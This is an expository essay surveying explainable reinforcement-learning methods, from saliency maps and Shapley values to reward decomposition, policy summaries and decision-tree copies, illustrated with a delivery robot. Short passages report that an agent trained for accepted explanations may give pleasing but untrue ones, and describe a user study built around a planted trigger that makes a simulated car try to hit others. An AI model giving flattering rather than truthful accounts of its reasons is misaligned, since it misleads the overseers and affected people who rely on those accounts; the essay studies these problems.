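- A reactive (zero-order) explanation covers the response to immediate inputs, such as which objects the car detected before it turned.
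- A disposition (first-order) explanation adds the agent's goals or beliefs, such as its aim of staying in the right lane for an approaching exit.
- A social (second-order) explanation adds what the agent inferred about other minds. The car slowed because a pedestrian seemed to intend to cross.
- A cultural (Nth-order) explanation adds what others expect of the agent. The car kept going because it had right of way and the pedestrian would expect it to.
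- A reflective (meta) explanation describes how the system produced or selected its explanation.

They use the name Broad-XAI for systems that would combine these levels in a conversation, and they find that most existing research stays at the reactive level. A higher-level explanation can be better only if the agent actually has the goals or beliefs it describes. The delivery robot has no model of what people intend, so if it said it had turned because the visitor looked about to cross, the explanation would be false, even though it would sound considerate.

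Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, argue that an agent with one preset goal has little need for explanations above the reactive level, because people often know the goal or can work it out by watching, and developers can otherwise add it to the explanation. This underestimates how much a reward function contains. The visitor knows that the robot delivers parcels, but she can't see how it weighs a collision against a delay.

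The table matches five audiences with a question each might ask about the robot.

| Audience | Question | Target | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Did the crowd or the time of day cause this turn? | Action | Reactive |
| Operator | Will the robot keep avoiding the lobby at busy times? | Recurring behaviour | Reactive |
| Teacher | Did my last correction change its route? | Course of learning | None of the five |
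| Affected person | How did it weigh the risk of hitting me against a delay? | Objective | Disposition |
| Regulator | Is it safe around people everywhere, and how did the company arrive at its explanation? | Policy | Reactive, disposition and reflective |

The teacher's question falls outside the levels because it is about a change in the policy, not a decision made under it. The audiences overlap, and a developer will at some point ask all of these questions. The list is also incomplete. The IEEE's P7001, a draft transparency standard that Dazeley and colleagues cite, adds accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses.

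An investigator usually has to explain a trajectory. Dazeley and colleagues cite the preliminary findings on an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. The car's system detected her six seconds before impact and determined at 1.3 seconds that emergency braking was necessary, but Uber had not enabled emergency braking, to avoid erratic driving. A saliency map from the moment of detection could have accurately shown that the system had registered the pedestrian, but it would not have explained why the car did not brake.

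The regulator needs the reflective level because an explanation can satisfy people without being true. Freiesleben and König distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. For the robot that takes the corridor every morning, "It is safer to avoid a crowded lobby" justifies the turn but doesn't explain it. Dazeley and colleagues add that a system trained to give explanations people accept may learn to give pleasing explanations instead of true ones. They expect companies with something to hide to resist revealing how they produce their explanations, and leave it to governments to compel disclosure.

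## Explaining a single action

When the visitor asks why the robot turned into the corridor on a busy morning, a developer could cite something the robot detected, such as the crowd in the lobby, or what the robot stood to gain or lose on each route. Methods that explain an action by its inputs mostly grew out of work on classifiers, and a developer can usually apply them after training. Methods that explain an action by its consequences use the agent's rewards, and several of them work only if the developer prepares for them before training.

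### Blurring parts of the screen

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) presents a saliency method for agents that play Atari games from the screen image. The method blurs one small patch of a frame, runs the network again, and measures how much its output changes. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes the ball's position uncertain. Earlier researchers had covered parts of photographs with grey squares, but a square adds edges and colours that can affect the output.

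The score for a patch centred on pixel (i, j) at time t is

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖πᵤ(I) − πᵤ(I′)‖²

Here I is the sequence of frames up to time t, and I′ is the same sequence with that patch blurred in the last frame. πᵤ is the list of raw scores the network gives the actions before it converts those scores into probabilities. The formula halves the sum of the squared changes in these scores. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction produces a map. The agents also estimate V, the expected return, and a second map shows which patches affect that estimate.

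To test the method on a known flaw, Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint pixels" to each frame that encoded an expert agent's preferred move, then trained agents to copy the expert. For a control group, they gave the hint pixels random values. In all three games tested, both groups scored at least as well as human players. The researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference.

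The maps were also useful for agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several agents' maps were dark over the ghosts that the player has to avoid. This led the researchers to check the reward function, where they found the explanation: the agents were not penalized for being caught.

Their account of Pong is less secure. Their agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching the games, they first thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But before the shot, the map was bright over the agent's paddle and dark over the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent are fully predictable. That may be right, but they inferred it from pictures. One could test it directly by making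 the opponent less predictable and checking whether the shot still works.

### Finding inputs that matter to the chosen action

Altering a patch of the input can change an agent's outputs even when that patch has little to do with the action the agent chose. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) found this problem in chess. Removing White's queen lowers the value of nearly every move, so earlier methods marked the queen as important even when it played no part in the tactic.

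The same thing happens at the junction. An earlier method by Iyer and colleagues (2018) scores an input by how much the chosen action's Q-value falls when the input is removed. If a developer hides the parcel from the robot, both routes lose 10 points because there is nothing to deliver. The corridor falls from 5 to −5 and the busy lobby from 4 to −6, so the robot still takes the corridor, but the parcel scores 5 − (−5) = 10. If the developer removes the crowd instead, the robot switches to the lobby, but the corridor is still worth 5, so the crowd scores 5 − 5 = 0. The method wrongly ranks the parcel above the crowd, although only removing the crowd changes the robot's route.

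Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA, corrects this by comparing each action with the alternatives. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

where â is the chosen action. With the crowd present, the corridor's share is e⁵ / (e⁴ + e⁵) = 0.73. Without the crowd it is e⁵ / (e⁸ + e⁵) = 0.05, a fall of Δp = 0.68. Hiding the parcel leaves the share at 0.73, so Δp = 0.

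SARFA also reduces the score of inputs that mainly affect the other actions. It measures how far their relative values shift, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, D, and converts this into K = 1 / (1 + D). The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

At the junction there is only one other action, so D = 0 and K = 1. The crowd scores 2 × 0.68 / 1.68 = 0.81, and the parcel scores 0.

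Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 100 chess puzzles. Three strong players marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move, and SARFA's maps matched their majority view better than the earlier methods did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, SARFA scored 0.92, and the score stayed the same when the researchers removed a piece the players considered irrelevant. This is good evidence that the maps make sense to chess players, but weaker evidence about Stockfish, the chess program they were explaining, because it searches through future positions and might have chosen the right move for reasons the players did not consider.

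SARFA works by removing things, so it cannot show that the absence of something mattered. In chess, an empty line of squares can be the reason for a move. In the evening, the robot goes through the lobby because nobody is there, so SARFA has no person to remove. SARFA also tests inputs one at a time. If a camera and a floor sensor both detect the crowd, hiding either one may change nothing, and both would score zero. A developer could discover this overlap by hiding both at once.

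### Testing a saliency map by changing the game

People usually go from noting which pixels matter to saying what the agent has learned, as Greydanus and colleagues did with Pong. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Forty of the claims included a hypothesis about what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

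Atrey and colleagues then tested three such hypotheses. Blurring changes the pixels but not the game, so the network may receive an image that could never occur in play. They instead used Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which a researcher can move objects or change the score. From each hypothesis, they predicted what should happen to the saliency map when the game changed, and they checked the prediction with three kinds of saliency map.

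The first hypothesis was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind the bricks, and the map is bright around the tunnel. If this brightness means that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the brightness should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways, but it did not. The tunnel was darker after a shift to the left and brighter after a shift to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.

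The second test used Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, where the score on the screen was often as bright as the player's figure. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to track its position on its usual route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, typically because the agent died early, while the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlations between the changes in reward and brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

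In the third test, also on Amidar, people had noticed that enemies seemed to grow brighter as they came closer, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Across 1,000 frames, distance and brightness were at most weakly related. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the change had almost no effect on brightness.

These results come from two games and one training algorithm, so they do not show how often such claims are wrong. The mistake was to infer from the maps what the agent had learned. The maps may still have been right about the pixels. The Breakout agent may have been sensitive to the tunnel in one place without having learned anything general about tunnels.

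This also exposes a weakness in a common test of faithfulness, meaning how far an explanation matches what produced the behaviour. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how researchers remove the features an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent performs much worse. An explanation that marked the score in Amidar as critical would do well on this test, because altering the score hurt the agent, but the test would not reveal what the agent used the score for.

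Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them. Suppose a map of the delivery robot's camera image is bright over the lobby floor. The robot may be responding to people's feet or to the morning sunlight. Running it in an empty lobby in the same light would show which.

### Shapley values for three different questions

Daniel Beechey, Thomas Smith and Özgür Şimşek introduced SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023). Like SHAP, it divides a quantity among the input features. The contribution of feature i is

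φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

F is the full set of features, and the sum covers every group C that leaves out feature i. The value v(C) is the quantity being explained, calculated with only the features in C known. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in C come before i. The second bracket is the change in v when feature i is added to C.

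The choice of v determines which question the answer addresses. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* uses separate versions for the agent's behaviour, for predictions of its return, and for the return itself. The junction shows how much they can differ. Suppose half of all runs meet a busy lobby, and the crowd reading is the only feature. When a feature is hidden, SVERL assumes that the agent acts as it does on average across all the states that match what it still knows. A robot without the crowd reading would therefore take each route half the time. On a busy morning, the crowd reading makes these contributions:

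| Quantity explained | With the reading | Without it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of taking the corridor | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | 5 | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| Outcome: average return from this state | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |

Without the reading, the prediction is 6.5, the average of 5 for busy runs and 8 for empty ones. A reading that the lobby is busy therefore lowers the prediction by 1.5 points. But it also lets the robot avoid the lobby, which raises the return by 0.5 compared with choosing at random. Someone who applied SHAP to the robot's value estimates and mistook the result for an explanation of its performance would conclude that the crowd sensor hurts performance.

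A feature can also affect behaviour without affecting the outcome. In one of Beechey and colleagues' examples, a car turns right because a road sign points right, but the left route is equally long. The sign therefore gets credit for the car's action but not for the return the car receives.

The numbers depend on what we assume the robot does when a feature is missing. Across all runs, the robot with its crowd reading averages 6.5. If the managers removed the sensor and retrained the robot, its best policy would be to take the lobby every time, averaging 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, a loss of 0.5. Under SVERL's assumption, the robot picks a route at random and averages 4.5 on busy runs and 6.5 on empty ones, or 5.5 overall, a loss of 1. Beechey and colleagues decided against retraining because it solves a different learning problem, and the new policy may have little to do with the old one. Managers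 need the 0.5 figure to decide whether the sensor is worth its price. The loss of 1 measures how much the present policy relies on the sensor, which is what a developer would need to know.

Correlated features cause a more serious problem. Suppose the lobby is busy every morning and empty every evening, and the robot also knows the time of day. Either feature alone is enough to predict the turn, so SVERL gives each of them 0.25, whether the robot responds to crowds or to the time. The two robots therefore look the same. An alternative method fills in hidden features without regard to the known ones. It gives the crowd reading 0.5 and the time 0 for the first robot, and the reverse for the second. But to calculate this, a developer has to run the policies on a morning with an empty lobby, which never happens in this building. Beechey and colleagues prefer their own version because a policy's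 response to an impossible state is hard to interpret, but in this case only that response distinguishes the two robots.

SVERL's main advantage is that anyone who accepts its assumptions knows exactly what each number means. However, it requires heavy computation. With 38 features there are about 275 billion possible groups, and the developer also has to estimate how often the agent visits each state. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the computation by training a model to estimate the contributions for all states together, but Rachum and colleagues note that this introduces its own errors. They also point out that the version for performance can give zero credit to a feature that matters greatly in the environment if knowing it would not help the agent decide. For instance, if every route were equally slippery on wet days, the weather would affect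 every return but get no credit.

### What would have changed the action

A counterfactual state is a situation similar to the real one in which the agent would have acted differently. For the robot on a busy morning, one example is the same junction with an empty lobby. The explanation could be more exact if the managers installed a better sensor that estimated the chance of a collision and retrained the robot to use it. The routes are equally good when that chance is 0.15, so on a morning when it is 0.2, the explanation would be that the robot would have taken the lobby if the chance had been below 0.15.

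People can understand such an explanation without knowing any formulas and can check it by putting the agent in the new situation. But it only shows where the policy switches from one action to another. The switch comes at 0.15 because the lobby saves 3 steps and the managers set the collision penalty at 20, and the explanation includes neither fact.

When an agent has many features, a good counterfactual state is hard to find. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic's *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* presents EARL, a software library with four methods for finding one. GANterfactual-RL trains a neural network on recorded states, then uses it to alter a state so that it resembles those in which the agent acts differently. The other three methods, all versions of RACCER, search through states that the agent can reach and favour those that are a few actions away, likely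 under the agent's policy, and not dependent on luck. One uses a tree search, another uses a faster search forward from the current state, and the third goes back a few steps and searches for other ways events could have gone.

The researchers compared them on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme, in which an agent moves bikes between five stations. They chose 100 states in which the agent's choice made a large difference. All four methods found a counterfactual in 99 per cent of cases, but the results were otherwise quite different:

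| Method | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 seconds | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER, looking ahead | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER, changing the past | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL is fast only after more than half a day of training. Nearly a fifth of the states it generated broke a basic rule, for example by putting more bikes at a station than it has room for. Such violations are easy to detect if someone has written down the rules.

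All four methods also change many features at once. The state has 38 features, so even the tree search changed about 12 of them on average. An operator told that the agent would have acted differently if 12 features had been different still does not know which of them mattered. The researchers also accepted any change of action, because there were hundreds of possible transfers. An operator who wanted to know why the agent had not sent bikes to one station might therefore get an answer about another. The researchers did not test the explanations on users.

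### Splitting the reward by type

The other family of methods starts from what the agent's choice was expected to bring. In 2019 Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed reward decomposition, which keeps a separate account for each kind of reward. The designer writes the reward function as a sum of parts, and the agent learns a Q-value for each part. The ordinary Q-value is the total:

Q(s, a) = Σ꜀ Q꜀(s, a)

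The robot's rewards divide naturally into delivery, time and safety. On a busy morning the accounts are:

| Route | Delivery | Time | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lobby | 10 | −2 | −4 | 4 |
| Corridor minus lobby | 0 | −3 | +4 | +1 |

The lobby's −4 for safety is the 0.2 chance of a collision multiplied by the penalty of 20. The last row is what *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a reward difference explanation. It answers the visitor's question by showing that the corridor loses 3 points for time but gains 4 for safety. With a penalty of 10, the gain in safety falls to 2 and the total becomes −1, so the robot goes through the lobby.

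With a dozen kinds of reward, the row would be too long to be useful, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also defined a minimal sufficient explanation. It uses the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the chosen action's total disadvantages. Suppose the managers also reward the robot for being quiet and for sparing the carpet, and the corridor is 0.5 better for noise and 0.2 worse for the carpet. The disadvantages add up to 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. The safety advantage of 4 is enough to outweigh them, so the explanation includes safety and leaves out noise. A second rule selects the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every included advantage is necessary. Here it selects time, so the full explanation is that the corridor's safety outweighs its slowness.

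For the explanation to be faithful, all the accounts must be based on the same future actions during training, namely those with the highest total. If the safety account were based on the robot always taking the safest next step, and the time account on it always taking the fastest, the two would describe different behavior, and neither would match what the robot actually does.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found in user studies that reward decomposition helped people identify an agent's priorities (*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*). Its main practical drawback is that the designer has to divide the reward before training. Some rewards also have no useful parts, such as that of a chess program that gets +1 for a win and nothing else.

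The accounts also contain the agent's estimates, which may be wrong even when they are reported accurately. The robot that learned to avoid the lobby every morning would report a safety gain of 4 even on a morning when the lobby was empty. A developer could catch this error by comparing the accounts with what happens. If the robot crosses an empty lobby a hundred times in the morning without a collision, its estimate of −4 for safety is wrong. The developer could not tell from the accounts that the time of day caused the error, so they would still need a method that tests inputs.

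### Splitting the reward by time

A Q-value can also be divided by when the rewards arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name temporal reward decomposition. The network estimates the reward for each of the next few steps, plus one figure for everything later, and these add up to the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + γ²E[r₃] + …

For the corridor, the robot's estimates are −1, −1, −1, −1 and +9, where the last figure includes both the final step and the delivery. Suppose that any collision in the lobby happens on the first step, just inside the door. The lobby's estimates are then −1 − 4 = −5 and +9. A reader can see that the robot delivers sooner through the lobby, and that whatever lowers the reward there happens on the first step.

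The method does not require the designer to divide the reward into types, so it also suits games with a single score. Towers and colleagues added it to existing Atari agents with some further training, and this hardly affected how well they played. But the −5 does not show what the loss consists of. It is also an average: the robot loses either 1 point or 21 on the first step, never 5. A certain loss of 5 would look the same, although a manager might feel very differently about it. Recording many first steps would show the difference.

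### Why Q-values are not enough

Yau, Russell and Hadfield studied an agent's intended outcomes, meaning the future that its value estimates are based on. They proved in 2020 that, without these preparations, it is impossible in general to work out intended outcomes from the agent's ordinary Q-values after training.

Crossing a busy lobby in 2 steps with a 0.2 chance of a collision has the same Q-value, 4, as crossing one in 6 steps with no chance of a collision. A robot trained in a building with the first lobby would take the same routes as a robot trained in a building with the second, but for different reasons. A method that uses only the Q-values has to give the same explanation for both robots, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

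Yau and colleagues record the missing information during training. Alongside its Q-values, the agent learns how often it can expect to visit each later state and take each action there, using almost the same update rule. The record would contain one delivery, 2 steps and 0.2 collisions for the first building, and one delivery, 6 steps and no collisions for the second. Multiplying these numbers by their rewards and adding the results should give back the Q-value, which provides a way to check the record. However, an agent that sees camera images has far too many possible states to count visits to each one.

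The proof is about what Q-values contain, and a developer may have other information. With a good simulator, the developer could send the robot through the lobby a thousand times and count the collisions. That would show what happens when the robot takes the lobby now, but not necessarily what it learned to expect, because the building may have changed since training.

### Causal explanations

Reward accounts show how much each route is worth but not how a route leads to its rewards. Madumal and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with the action influence model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each arrow belongs to an action. Equations fitted to data from the agent's runs give the size of each effect. For the robot, one arrow would run from the crowd to collisions and apply only if the robot takes the lobby. Another would run from collisions to the return. To explain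 why the robot did not take the lobby, the software follows the arrows and reports that the lobby was busy, that taking it would have caused 0.2 collisions on average, and that collisions lower the return. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends this to actions that help later by making another action possible, such as fetching a key card to open a door.

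An expert has to draw the arrows in advance and may get them wrong. In a building where the lobby is busy every morning and at no other time, an arrow from the time of day to collisions would fit the data just as well as one from the crowd. Only an unusual morning would reveal the mistake. Even a perfect diagram describes how the building works, which is not always what the agent responds to. The robot that goes by the time of day would get the same explanation about crowds and collisions as the one that goes by the crowd, although for the first robot this would justify the turn without explaining why the robot made it.

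In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) try to learn the arrows from data. They argue that tying arrows to actions works poorly in strategy games, where one player controls many units at once. Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game. They describe each moment of play by how many units of each type each side has. For every pair of these counts, they fit a statistical model that predicts how one will change, given the other and everything else. They draw an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimated effects have the same sign. A player can then pick a moment in the game and ask what would probably follow if one side had more of some unit.

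Zhang and colleagues checked faithfulness by using the arrows to predict the agent's actions in four simpler tests. In a reduced version of MicroRTS, 86 per cent of these predictions were correct, compared with 80 per cent for a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions. In CartPole, an easy balancing task, the decision tree did better, with 94 per cent against 91. Learning the diagram took half a second at most, while two older algorithms took up to about 9 and 23 seconds.

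The arrows come from watching the agent play, so they are causal only if the description includes everything that affects both ends of an arrow. Zhang and colleagues had to add the time since the start of the game because things that tend to happen at the same stage could otherwise look like cause and effect. Some arrows also describe the game more than the agent. For example, one runs from the number of barracks to the number of light units, but barracks produce light units whoever is playing. Zhang and colleagues describe the diagrams as readable stand-ins for the agent's behaviour, not as a record of what its network computes. Experts also still have to choose what to count.

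### Trade-offs across longer stretches of behaviour

For some agents, a single action is too small to be worth explaining. A walking robot adjusts its joints many times a second, and hardly anyone wants to know why it bent one knee slightly at a particular moment. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) applies the idea of separate reward accounts to short stretches of movement instead. Its agents have two objectives and are given a weight for each. One agent controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that must balance speed against energy use.

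TREX cuts recordings of the agent into pieces of 20 steps and groups similar pieces into clusters. It then trains a new policy on all the recordings, and further policies on the recordings with one cluster left out. If leaving out a cluster makes a running agent faster but increases its energy use, the movements in that cluster must have saved energy but reduced speed.

With equal weights on the two objectives, this worked well for HalfCheetah. Leaving out one cluster raised the speed score by 34 per cent and lowered the energy-saving score by 15 per cent. Videos showed that this cluster contained short, slow hops. Leaving out a cluster of long strides had the opposite effect. The paper's discussion section reverses the result for the hops, but its figures and videos agree. When speed had three times the weight of energy, leaving out any one cluster made almost no difference.

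The comparison can mislead if a policy gets worse only because it had less data to learn from. A drop in both scores suggests this but doesn't prove it. In Ant, a four-legged robot that earns points for moving in two directions, leaving out one cluster lowered both scores. The researchers had to watch the videos to find that the cluster contained fast diagonal movement, which helps with both. TREX also explains the newly trained policy rather than the original agent. In the HalfCheetah test with equal weights, the new policy scored 1,781 for speed and the original scored 1,975, so the two ran somewhat differently.

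## Describing a whole policy

A manager deciding whether the delivery robot can work unattended needs to know how it behaves in general, and explaining its turns one at a time would take too long. A developer could show her a few selected scenes, let her search recordings for situations she cares about, or give her a readable version of the policy.

### Showing selected scenes

Most of what an agent does is routine, so watching it for an hour is a slow way to get to know it. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, presented an algorithm that picks out short clips of the moments when the agent's choice mattered most. It scores the importance of a state by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values:

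I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and calculates this score at every step. It saves states until the summary is full. After that, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring state in the summary only if it scores higher. The algorithm also saves the steps just before and after each chosen state to give viewers some context. Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations for each summary and kept five clips of 40 states each.

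We can try this on the delivery robot by adding a state to the example. In another hallway, the robot is two moves from its goal, and a person standing directly ahead will leave after one step. If the robot waits, it needs three steps and gets a return of 10 − 3 = 7. If it advances, it hits the person and gets a return of 10 − 2 − 20 = −12.

| State | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
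| Person ahead | wait, 7 | advance, −12 | 19 |
| Junction, empty lobby | lobby, 8 | corridor, 5 | 3 |
| Junction, busy lobby | corridor, 5 | lobby, 4 | 1 |

A summary with room for one clip shows the robot stopping for the person. The turn into the corridor on a busy morning ranks last because the robot's choice there makes little difference to its expected reward. This summary may suit a manager who mainly wants to know whether the robot is safe, but it won't help visitors, who ask about the turn.

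The score also relies on the agent's own Q-values, which makes it least reliable for badly trained agents. A robot that had never learned to avoid collisions might value advancing at 8 and waiting at 7. The gap would be only 1, so the summary could leave out the most dangerous thing the robot does. Irrelevant actions can distort the score too. Suppose the robot could reverse into a wall at the busy junction, losing a step and 20 points before it carried on. The junction would then score 5 − (−16) = 21 and move to the top of the list, although the choice between the two routes would not have changed. Amir and Amir acknowledge both weaknesses. They add that summaries should show how often each situation comes up, so that viewers don't give a single event too much weight.

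If the most important states are all alike, the summary may show the robot stopping for someone five times. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state scores higher. This leaves room for scenes that are less important but different.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents of different ability. Participants watched clips of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. In the first experiment, 40 people picked the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips. They did much worse with clips from the start of play, in which the best agent seemed to take more risks. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV further improved choices between the two agents that were hardest to tell apart. People's confidence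 was a poor indicator of their accuracy. In one comparison, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident.

HIGHLIGHTS became a common baseline, and *From Actions to Words* (2025), which proposes written summaries of policies, still used it in its user study. But Amitai and Amir point out in *I Don't Think So* (2021) that two agents can get similar summaries even if one is far better overall, as long as they act alike in the most important states. The robot that responds to crowds and the one that avoids the lobby every morning would both stop for the person in the hallway. Amitai and Amir instead summarise the disagreements between two agents. For these robots, the summary would show a morning with an empty lobby.

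### Letting people search for behaviour

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets viewers choose which clips of an agent to watch. They use drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start, how it should end, and what should change or stay the same in between. In a driving simulator, for example, they might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The software translates this description into temporal logic, a formal notation for words such as "always" and "until", and searches a library of recorded runs. It reads a recording forwards until it finds the end of a matching clip, then backwards to find the start. An expert has to choose the terms in the menus beforehand, but the software doesn't need the agent's Q-values or access to its network.

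The visitor could use such a system to ask for runs that start at the junction when the lobby is busy, and see the turn that HIGHLIGHTS left out. She could then ask for mornings with an empty lobby, which would tell her which of the two robots she was watching. If the library contains no such morning, she gets no clips, because the system can find only what the agent has already done. One participant in the user studies misunderstood this and gave the car what they thought was a difficult task, to see whether it would crash.

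Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people with no background in logic could use the system. They recruited 40 people, trained them for about ten minutes, and asked them to match queries with clips and written descriptions, choosing from four options each time. About 90 per cent of answers were correct on four of the six questions, and people did better than chance on all six. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

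In the second study, 13 graduate students looked for a fault that the researchers had planted. A simulated car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then tried to hit other cars. Eight students searched for this trigger with ASQ-IT, and five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Four of the eight identified the exact trigger in their final answer, compared with one of the five. On a scale from 0 to 3, the ASQ-IT group averaged 1.9 and the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group averaged 1.4.

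The evidence for ASQ-IT's advantage is weaker than the researchers suggest. All the students watched the same two clips of this fault and made their first guesses before investigating it with either system. At that point the HIGHLIGHTS group was ahead by 2.0 to 1.0. Its score later fell partly because students could earn 2 points by naming the right trigger among several guesses at first, but could not give several guesses in their final answer. With so few students, the ASQ-IT group's improvement could also be partly luck.

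The students' comments are more informative than the scores. HIGHLIGHTS users complained that the clips tended to show moments close to a crash, but not necessarily its cause. The importance score makes this likely, since the gap between Q-values is widest just before a crash. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for an overview, then using ASQ-IT to investigate particular behaviours.

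### Copying a policy into a decision tree

With a readable policy, people can read the rule behind the agent's behaviour instead of inferring it from clips. One common form is a decision tree, in which yes-or-no questions lead to an action. At the junction, the robot's tree needs only one question, whether the lobby is busy. Saulières counts 54 works that give the agent a readable policy from the start and 34 that train a readable copy, known as a surrogate model, of an opaque policy. Half of the 34 use decision trees.

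A tree can be trained to copy the agent by predicting its recorded actions from the state, but the tree often fails once it is in control. Suppose the robot always drives down the middle of the corridor. Sooner or later the tree makes a small steering error and drifts towards the wall. The recordings contain no examples of steering away from a wall, because the original robot never went near one. The tree's next action is little better than a guess, and it may lead to states that are even less familiar.

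An algorithm called DAgger, from 2011, addresses this by running the copy and looking up what the original would have done in each state the copy reaches. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on it to create VIPER, which works as follows:

1. Run the original agent and record its action in every state.
2. Train a decision tree on these records.
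3. Run the tree, and record the original agent's action in every state the tree reaches.
4. Add these corrections to the data, train a new tree, and repeat.
5. Keep the tree that performs best.

VIPER improves on DAgger by giving more weight to states where a mistake would be expensive. Each time it trains a tree, it draws examples from the data in proportion to

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If the agent always takes its best action, V is the highest Q-value, so this weight equals the HIGHLIGHTS score. The state with the person ahead has a weight of 19, and the busy junction has a weight of 1. If both are equally common in the data, the tree trains on the state with the person ahead 19 times as often as on the junction.

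The weighting makes the trees much smaller. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and end points) that won by the maximum of 21 points, as the original network did. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. The trees could not show how the network used the pixels of the screen image, because their own inputs were a few features such as the ball's position and speed.

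A copy that performs well can still be a poor explanation. Suppose a tree leaves out the question about the crowd and always sends the robot through the lobby. If the lobby is busy in half of all runs, the tree averages 6, compared with 6.5 for the original robot. It keeps 92 per cent of the return but chooses a different route from the robot on every busy morning. Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme task, in which one copy matches the original in all but one state and earns no reward, while another differs from it in almost every state and earns nearly the full reward. Judging a copy therefore requires measuring both how much return it loses and how often its actions match the original's.

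*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees were not the best possible for their size. *MoËT* (2019) uses several small trees for different regions of the state space. In one of its tests, two trees of depth zero were enough, while VIPER's best tree had a depth of six. But a tree of depth zero always gives the same action, so the choice of action depended entirely on the rule that chose between the trees.

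### Rules, programs and formulas

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that when no tree fits the original agent well, the copy performs poorly. The alternative is to train the agent with a readable policy from the start, so that the policy people read is the one that acts, but such a policy is hard to train. On the cart-pole balancing task, Bastani and colleagues tried an older method that learns a tree directly. It scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs, while a VIPER tree with three nodes scored the full 200.

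Programs can express some policies more compactly than trees because they can do arithmetic. An ordinary tree has a fixed output at each end point, so it needs many end points to approximate a force that varies smoothly. In 2018 Verma and colleagues searched for short programs that could drive a simulated racing car, using a neural network's driving as a guide. Such searches are hard because changing one symbol can alter everything a program does. Bastani and colleagues note that neural networks outperformed these programs even on cart-pole. Among works on policies that are readable from the start, Saulières counts 12 that use rules and three that use programs. A single rule is easier to read than a program, but several rules may apply to the same state, or none may.

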